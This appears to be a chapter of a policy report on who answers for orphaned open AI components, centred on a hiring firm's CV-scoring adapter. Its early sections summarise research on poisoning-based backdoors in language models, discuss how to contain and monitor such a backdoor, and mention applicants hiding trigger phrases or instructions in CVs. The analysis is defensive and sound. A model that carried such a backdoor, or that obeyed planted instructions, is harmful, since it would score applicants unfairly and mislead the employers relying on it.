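An honest publisher can release a model with a backdoor, because someone else may have planted documents in the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor at every size. If each document had 1,000 tokens, they would make up about a millionth of the largest training set. Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models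 hard to attack. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

The hiring firm's base model has 8 billion weights, which is within that range of sizes. But it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times the largest amount in the experiments, so the same number of documents might not be enough to compromise it. Still, the firm can't assume that a large training set has made an attack harmless by diluting it. The publisher might not know about the attack, so even a supplier that answered every question honestly could give false reassurance.

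### Working out a trigger from examples

Defenders are better placed against backdoors introduced through poisoned data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who affect a model only through the labels on its training examples, which mark some inputs as triggers and others as ordinary. The model has to learn the secret rule for telling them apart from those examples, so someone else with the weights and as many labelled examples can learn it too by repeating the training. If a rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the attacker can't teach it to the model this way.

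Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In each test, the attacker and an examiner had the same number of examples, including 10,000 triggers. The table shows how accurately each side's model distinguished new triggers from ordinary inputs, averaged over the four language models, where guessing would give 50%.

| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Examiner's model |
|---|---|---|
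| Easy rule about a list of numbers | 90% | 89% |
| Rule that is very hard to learn | 50% | 50% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Pattern of word choice | 90% | 88% |

With every rule tested, the examiner did about as well as the attacker. But the hiring firm has no examples of triggers, so Kaneko also tried letting the examiner find its own by using an older search method on the compromised model. The trigger here was a set of phrases that all had to appear together. With one or two phrases, the examiner needed no extra examples. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many. With ten, it usually failed even with 10,000 examples.

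That search also started from a known response, the one the backdoor produced, and looked for inputs that led to it. The hiring firm doesn't know whether its adapter has a backdoor, let alone what the backdoor does, though an undeserved high score would be a sensible guess. Kaneko's result is about working out a rule, not detecting whether one exists. It also doesn't cover an attacker who writes a backdoor directly into the weights, which the adapter's maker could have done.

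The method would be most useful to the firm after an incident. If employers caught several applicants using odd phrases to raise their scores, the firm could use those CVs as examples and try to work out the whole rule. Otherwise it would have to block one phrase at a time while the attacker sold new ones.

### Is containment enough?

One reply is that engineers do not need to prove a component sound if they assume it will fail, restrict what it can do, watch it and keep a way to switch it off. The infusion pump's monitoring unit works this way, and it protects the patient from faults that nobody has thought of.

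To contain a possible backdoor, the hiring firm should first limit the adapter's privileges. The adapter should receive one CV and one job description at a time. The program that runs it should have no internet connection and no access to other applicants' files, and should pass on only a whole number from 0 to 100. A backdoor then can't leak personal data or send an email. Similar limits would prevent much of the possible harm from an AI agent that can spend money and write to customers.

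Containment does much less for a system whose only output is a score, because the score itself can do the harm. Containment works best when a simple check can block a dangerous output. For instance, a confirmation button on the voice-controlled hob would work however badly the adapter misinterpreted the owner's command. There is no such check for a score of 41 given to an applicant who deserved 75.

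The firm can still monitor the scores. Suppose recruiters read a random 5% of all CVs without seeing the scores and then compare their opinions with the adapter's. If ten applicants a year use a secret phrase, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

The chance of catching one is higher than that, because recruiters read the highest-scoring CVs anyway and should notice an unqualified applicant with a score of 98. But they may never see the CV of a good applicant who scored 41. Monitoring is therefore better at catching applicants who cheat than at protecting those the adapter scores unfairly, so the firm should take most of its sample from the low scores.

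A more thorough form of containment is to make the score matter less. If recruiters read every CV and used the scores only to decide which to read first, a secret trigger could do little more than move somebody up the queue. The absence of a trigger would arguably no longer be a critical characteristic, and the firm could then dedicate the adapter. But reading 200,000 CVs at two minutes each would take about 6,700 hours, or roughly four recruiters working full-time for a year, and employers buy the software to avoid that work.

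Containment matters more than proof of soundness for the hob, and for most systems whose dangerous actions are easy to recognise from outside. In hiring, the firm needs containment too, but it shouldn't replace knowing how the adapter was made. The replacement adapter the firm plans to train by 31 March would help, because the firm could check the training data and supervise the training. The old adapter never had this kind of inspection during manufacture. The firm would still have to rely on tests and containment for the base model.

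## Organisations that could take the missing supplier's place

The hiring firm's tests help it decide whether to use the adapter, but the firm still has no supplier to repair the adapter, report faults or compensate anyone for losses. Other organisations might do some of this. Several already do so for open-source software and a few for AI models, though most promise less than their customers might expect.

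### Renting an open model from a cloud company

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out models from many makers through a catalogue called Bedrock. An integrator that pays AWS to run an open model instead of downloading it has a contract with a company that is easy to find and able to pay. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, AWS sells the open models of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google there, while Anthropic and Cohere sell their own.

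AWS classifies the models it sells for others as "Third-Party Content". For most of the Qwen models, the extra terms are only a link to the licence file on Hugging Face. A paying customer therefore gets the same licence, with the same disclaimer, as someone who downloads the weights for free.

In its general customer agreement, AWS (2026) promises to defend customers against claims that its services infringe intellectual property rights. But the agreement's definition of services excludes third-party content, and AWS gives no warranty on that content. A second indemnity, in the service terms AWS updated in May 2026, covers what AI models generate, but only for listed Amazon products, such as its Nova and Titan models. ConductAtlas' *AWS Service Terms*, which tracks changes to these terms, reports that AWS has since added another of its own services to the list.

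For most other losses, the customer agreement limits AWS's liability to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. An integrator that spends €1,000 a month on the service could recover at most €12,000, even if an employer were claiming €300,000 from it. For EU customers, the limit does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

AWS promises customers 12 months' notice before it discontinues an important function of a service they use. Publishers who release their work for free don't have to give such notice. The promise may not help if AWS drops a single open model, because third-party content is not a service, but AWS separately publishes retirement dates for Bedrock models.

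If the hiring firm ran its orphaned adapter on AWS's computers, it would take on a new risk and in effect become the accountable supplier of a file whose maker it cannot find. Under the agreement, files that a customer uploads are the customer's own content. The firm would have to guarantee that it or its licensors own all the rights in the adapter, though it has no way of knowing whether this is true. It would also have to defend AWS if somebody claimed that the adapter infringed their rights.

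Google treats other companies' models much the same way. Google Cloud offers one indemnity for the output of its AI services and another for the data it used to train its models. The list of covered services that Google Cloud (2026) issued in April contains five model families, all Google's own. It does not include Gemma, whose weights Google gives away.

### Makers that stand behind their own models

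A company that sells its own model usually promises a little more. Under the contracts on the Bedrock page, Anthropic defends paying customers against intellectual property claims about its models' output or training data. Cohere offers similar protection for its models and their output, and provides some technical support by email. Anthropic does not cover claims that arise from a customer's modifications, and Cohere does not cover claims about output if fine-tuning caused them. Neither company promises accurate answers. Cohere caps its liability for most other claims at six months' fees or $500, whichever is greater.

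These are mainly models that customers rent, but a company can also offer an indemnity for weights it gives away. IBM publishes its Granite language models under Apache 2.0 and indemnifies customers who pay to use them on its watsonx platform against intellectual property claims over the models' output. Red Hat, which IBM owns, has offered an indemnity for Granite models to subscribers of its version of Linux for AI. Somebody who downloads the weights without paying gets neither indemnity. Section 9 of the Apache licence allows this arrangement.

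None of these indemnities would help if the hiring firm's software scored applicants unfairly, because they cover only intellectual property. A large customer might negotiate better terms, but a small firm would normally have to accept the standard ones. The firm therefore gave up less by downloading its base model than the list of six supplier functions suggests. It lost a contractual right to some notice and possibly protection from copyright claims, but it probably would not have got a warranty of fair scoring from anyone.

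Software companies also pass disclaimers down the supply chain to their customers. Hyland's *Additional AI Terms* (2026) state that models supplied through Bedrock come with AWS's terms and, where applicable, those of the model's maker. An employer that buys software on such terms may be two contracts away from the maker and have no promise from anyone about the model.

### Tidelift and paid maintainers

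Depierre wrote that he would happily become a supplier for a fair price. Tidelift built a business on that idea by charging companies a subscription and paying the maintainers of the free software those companies use, who make commitments in return. The software company Sonar agreed to buy Tidelift in December 2024 and continues the programme.

Tidelift's *Maintainers* describes what the company asks of the maintainers it pays. Tidelift verifies each maintainer's identity. Maintainers must protect their accounts with more than a password, review who else can publish releases, and have a policy for handling vulnerabilities. If someone finds a vulnerability, they must release a fixed version and explain who is likely to be affected and whether a workaround exists. Maintainers who want to stop must give Tidelift written notice, and Tidelift then tries to arrange for someone else to take over.

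So Tidelift provides identity, information, repair and notice, four of the six things in a supply contract. It may also have provided part of a fifth, because a description of the company on an Atlassian event page listed "indemnification" for licensing among the benefits of a subscription. That description is advertising, however, and does not show how much Tidelift would have paid.

Under Tidelift's *Lifter agreement* (2019), the maintainer signs a contract with Tidelift, not with the companies that use the software. A customer with a broken library therefore has to complain to Tidelift. In *Lifting Agreement*, Mitchell (2018) found "not one whiff of evil" in an early version of the contract, but he could not tell exactly what maintainers were promising to do for customers. Tidelift's current description is much more specific, though customers should still check that their own contract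 contains the same promises.

Sonar's Tidelift is aimed at maintainers of software packages. A similar service for adapters seems possible, but many adapters have too few business users to pay for it. If an adapter's maker wanted €500 a month to answer questions, watch for faults and retrain the adapter when necessary, the annual cost would be €6,000. Split equally, that is €20 each for 300 companies but €2,000 each for three. At the higher price, a company might prefer to train its own adapter, provided it has the data.

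A service like Tidelift also needs the maker to be available to sign an agreement. It could have kept the hiring firm's adapter from becoming orphaned, or at least given the firm some warning. Now that the account is gone, the service could only pay someone who has never seen the training data to maintain the adapter.

### What a host owes its users

Hugging Face has an address and a working relationship with its users, even when a publisher does not. But its terms of service make users responsible for what they upload, and it offers the site without a warranty. It scans files for malicious code, but the scans do not test how an adapter scores CVs.

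The EU's Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms, requires only a little more of hosts. A host is not liable for illegal material it does not know about, as long as it acts quickly after finding out. Member states may not make hosts monitor everything they store. A host must let anyone report illegal content, and if it removes something, it must give the uploader its reasons. It does not have to tell people who have already downloaded the file.

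Online platforms where consumers buy from traders face a stricter rule. If a platform learns that a trader has sold an illegal product through it, it must warn everyone who bought that product there in the previous six months and whose contact details it has. If it lacks some buyers' details, it must also publish the warning on its site. The rule does not cover free downloads by businesses, and publishing an adapter that is only unfair or unreliable may not be illegal.

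There is a good case for extending something like this rule to models and datasets. Often only the host knows when a publisher deletes an account, transfers a model or withdraws a file. It could let integrators register the components they use, and email them when one of these things happens. Part of this system already exists on Hugging Face, where publishers can require users to share their contact details before downloading a model. The host could also keep a page recording why a file was withdrawn, and permanently reserve the names of deleted accounts. These measures would have given users of Stable Diffusion 1.5 a clearer warning, and would stop strangers from taking over abandoned names, as happened with the orphaned models in Google's and Microsoft's catalogues.

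A host would struggle to vouch for the quality of every upload. Reviewing each of Hugging Face's 2 million models for half an hour would take a million hours, or about 600 people working full-time for a year, and half an hour is not enough to find an unfair scoring pattern. A host that had to answer for every upload would probably remove most work by unknown individuals. Some of those people would move to file-sharing networks, where nobody removes anything.

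Whether to require publishers to identify themselves is harder to decide. It would help integrators, but some people have good reasons to publish under a pseudonym, and identifying themselves would not oblige publishers to answer questions. An optional badge for publishers who have proved their identity to the host seems a better first step. Integrators with high-risk systems could then require the badge, while hobbyists could ignore it.

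### Could a foundation look after weights?

Foundations often keep an open-source project going after its founders lose interest. They own the project's name, control its website and raise money for it. If model weights are not software, a foundation that looks after them is not a steward under the Cyber Resilience Act, but it can still do a steward's work voluntarily.

A few examples already exist. RWKV, a family of open language models, is a project of the LF AI & Data Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. Mozilla runs Common Voice, a collection of speech that volunteers record for publication. An integrator that uses Common Voice knows who collected the recordings and why, and can write to Mozilla. The hiring firm knows far less about where its CVs came from. But the makers of RWKV and Common Voice are still around, and a foundation that adopted orphaned models from strangers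 would have a harder job.

A foundation that received only a model's weights could keep them online, post warnings and collect fault reports, but it would usually need the training data, the training program and money for computing to repair the model properly. It should ask for the data and the program when it accepts a model. If it cannot get them, it should describe itself as an archive so that users don't expect repairs.

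OpenEuroLLM, a publicly funded project, is building language models for all the EU's official languages. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Communication on European Tech Sovereignty* (2026) put its cost at €38 million, of which the EU pays €20 million. The project intends to publish its training data, training programs and evaluation measures as well as its weights. If it does, another organisation could in principle take over the models when the grant ends.

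The Commission also wants a European Digital Public Infrastructure Foundation to look after software that the EU has paid for, starting with the programs behind its digital identity wallet. One branch would host open-source AI. The foundation was still a plan in June 2026. It would presumably accept models developed with public funding, but not an adapter from a deleted account.

### The EU's Open Source Strategy

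The European Commission published its strategy in *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* on 3 June 2026. The Commission admits that its earlier funding, €800 million in the current budget period, did not focus on keeping projects going over the long term. It now proposes several measures that would do part of a missing supplier's work.

An Open Source Maintenance Instrument would pay for the upkeep and security of essential components and enable Europe to fork projects. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would help draw up a list of the EU's most dangerous dependencies on open-source software, building on the component lists that manufacturers must keep under the Cyber Resilience Act. ENISA would also support mirroring, or keeping copies of source code and software packages in case the originals become unavailable. A "stewardship toolkit" would explain how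 to set up a foundation in the EU, including its legal form and how it could earn money.

| Measure | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Grants to small internet projects since 2018 | About €190 million for more than 1,700 projects; the current ones end by 2027 |
| Open AI models | €50 million allocated from the EU's research programme, plus €20 million for OpenEuroLLM |
| Voluntary security attestations for open-source software | The Commission had hired outside help to develop them |
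| Maintenance instrument | Planned |
| List of critical dependencies | Planned |
| Mirroring | Planned |
| Stewardship toolkit | Planned |
| Foundation with an AI branch | Planned |

The Commission estimates that the public and private sectors "will need" to find €2 billion over seven years for the whole strategy. No one has approved a budget for this amount. It is about €286 million a year, or roughly 0.1% of the €264 billion that, by the Commission's figures, the EU spends each year, mostly on American proprietary technology. The Free Software Foundation Europe welcomes the maintenance instrument but considers the sum small (*EU Tech Sovereignty*, 2026).

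Others were more satisfied. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) had asked for a European fund to pay for maintenance and considers that the strategy answers its request. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package Finally Puts Open Source* emphasises the value of the help for foundations, which currently must deal with 27 national legal systems. The Commission has promised only a feasibility study on a single set of rules for foundations.

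It is unclear how much of this would apply to AI components. The strategy defines open source as software under an approved licence, and the mirroring plan mentions source code and packages but not weights. But the Commission wants to fund open AI models, and one of its measures of success counts funding calls that include them. The Commission should add popular models to the mirroring plan, because withdrawing a base model also disables every adapter made for it. The models would need little storage, since the files of an 8-billion-weight model fit on a memory stick.

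Even a generous version of the strategy would not help the hiring firm's adapter. A list of critical dependencies is for components that thousands of organisations share, so it will never include an adapter with three business users, however much they depend on it.

### Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which began as the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022, uses public money to pay developers to improve and secure widely used open-source software. Curl, whose lead developer had received MetLife's questionnaire earlier that year, was among the first projects it supported. In May 2026, OpenForum Europe's *European Industry and Civil Society Call for Open Source Maintenance Funding* (2026) asked the Commission for an EU-wide Sovereign Tech Fund.

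The agency contracts developers for specific pieces of work. If a developer does not deliver, the agency can complain, but a company that uses the software cannot. Users therefore get better code but no accountable supplier. Funding this work is a good use of public money for a library that runs in millions of products, because no single user has enough reason to pay for repairs that help all the others.

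The agency concentrates on basic software such as libraries and programming tools. It could sensibly pay for the programs that load and run models, which nearly every integrator needs. Paying for repairs to a model's weights would be harder to justify unless the maker had released the training data.

### Governments that test open models

Governments have also begun to evaluate models themselves. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own computers and compared the models with American ones. It found that AI agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

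A finding like this is useful to an integrator. If the hiring firm had chosen one of these models, the finding would have given it good reason to check carefully whether applicants could raise their scores by hiding instructions in their CVs. CAISI has expertise and computing power that a small firm lacks, and it can publish one set of results for everyone so that each firm does not have to repeat the same tests.

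But an evaluation covers only particular versions on particular tasks. CAISI did not test how the models rank job applicants, and an adapter can change a model's behaviour so much that the results no longer apply. CAISI also assesses the AI of foreign competitors, so it chooses models partly for reasons that have little to do with which ones integrators use most. The DeepSeek results were public and specific enough for others to check, which matters more than why CAISI chose those models.

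CAISI accepts no responsibility for the models it evaluates. If one later harms somebody, the integrator cannot claim against CAISI for missing the fault in its tests. CAISI also doesn't repair models or keep a list of users to warn. The hiring firm can file a CAISI evaluation of its base model as evidence, but it still needs its own tests of the finished system.

### Insurance against a component nobody can explain

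An insurer can replace the supplier's remedy, though not the supplier itself, by agreeing to pay the integrator if a certain kind of loss occurs. It does not need to find the adapter's maker to do this. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. The hiring firm would need to show how well its system performed at the start, and could use its test records to do so.

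Other insurers are withdrawing cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A company whose policy did not mention AI may therefore lose cover for generative AI at renewal. The hiring firm should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers discrimination claims caused by an AI score, and whether using a downloaded component affects that cover. It should also disclose that the adapter's maker is unknown, because an insurer may refuse to pay if a customer has concealed something important.

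Besides lacking past claims to learn from, insurers have reason to be cautious because a fault in one widely used model could cause many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of a €500,000 claim. If their systems fail independently, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year, costing €5 million, and will very rarely see more than 20. If all 1,000 firms use the same base model and its faults affect them all together, the insurer will pay nothing in most years, but about once in a hundred years it will receive 1,000 claims and owe €500 million. The average annual cost is the same in both cases, but the second could bankrupt the insurer. Real portfolios are somewhere in between, and insurers cannot easily tell where unless their customers list the models they use.

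For an integrator, the main weakness of insurance is that it has to be renewed. Professional liability policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, but people can bring product liability claims for ten years or more. An insurer worried about orphaned components can decline to renew while the integrator's product is still in use. The integrator also pays the premium, so insurance replaces an uncertain loss with a regular bill, and the publisher pays nothing.

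Insurance premiums can give firms a financial reason to choose documented components. If an insurer charges €15,000 a year for a system with an unexplained adapter and €6,000 for one with a documented adapter, the hiring firm saves €9,000 a year by switching, which it can put towards finding a documented one. This works only if insurers examine the components. With so few past claims, they may rely on a questionnaire that a careless firm can answer as easily as a careful one.

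### A fund for people nobody else compensates

Insurance does not help someone injured by an integrator that had no policy and has gone bankrupt. Road traffic law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. EU law requires every member state to have a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified vehicles, and motor insurers commonly finance these bodies. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a comparable fund for harm caused by robots, alongside compulsory insurance, but no such fund exists for AI components.

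The comparison with an unidentified driver suits a pseudonymous publisher fairly well, but a driver who flees has usually left no one else to blame, whereas an integrator chose the component and put it in a product. A fund should therefore pay only when the integrator and its insurer cannot. It should also charge more to companies that take greater risks. Suppose a fund needs €10 million a year from 5,000 integrators, and 500 of them use components with no maintainer. A flat charge would be €2,000 each. If those 500 paid five times the ordinary rate, x, the fund would need

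4,500x + 500 × 5x = €10 million, so x ≈ €1,430

The careful majority would each pay about €1,430, and the others about €7,140 each. The difference gives a company some reason to find a component with a maintainer, though somebody would have to check what each company declared.

A fund would also have to decide which losses to cover. If it copied the Product Liability Directive, it would pay for the burned hand but not for the job an applicant lost because of an unfair score. Covering lost jobs would cost more and would require the fund to judge whether the applicant would otherwise have been hired, which is difficult even for a court. Physical injury is the sensible place to begin, although that would exclude the people the hiring firm's software is most likely to harm.

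### Who provides what

In the table, "identity" means that the user can find the organisation and knows what it has promised, not that the organisation can identify the component's maker.

| Candidate | Identity | Information | Warranty | Repair | Notice | Remedy | Who pays | Available for AI components? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company selling others' open models | Yes | Some | No | Of its service only | Of changes to its service | Capped; no indemnity for the weights | Customer | Yes, for popular models |
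| Maker selling promises about its own open weights | Yes | Yes | Rarely | At will | Usually | Intellectual property claims | Customer | Yes, from a few companies |
| Paid maintainers, as at Tidelift | Yes | Yes | No, but agreed practices | Yes | Yes | Perhaps for licensing | Subscribers | No, software only |
| Host | Yes | What publishers supply | No | No | Little | No | Host and its paying customers | Yes |
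| Foundation | Yes | Yes | No | If it has the data and money | At will | No | Members and donors | In a few cases |
| EU maintenance instrument | Yes | List of dependencies | No | Would pay others | Unclear | No | Public and private funds | Planned, for software |
| Sovereign Tech Agency | Yes | Some | No | Pays others | No | No | German taxpayers | No, mainly basic software |
| Government evaluator | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only by publishing results | No | Taxpayers | Yes, for a few prominent models |
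| Insurer | Yes | No | No | No | No | Within the policy | Integrator | Yes, with growing exclusions |
| Compensation fund | Yes | No | No | No | No | For injured people only | Integrators or insurers | No |
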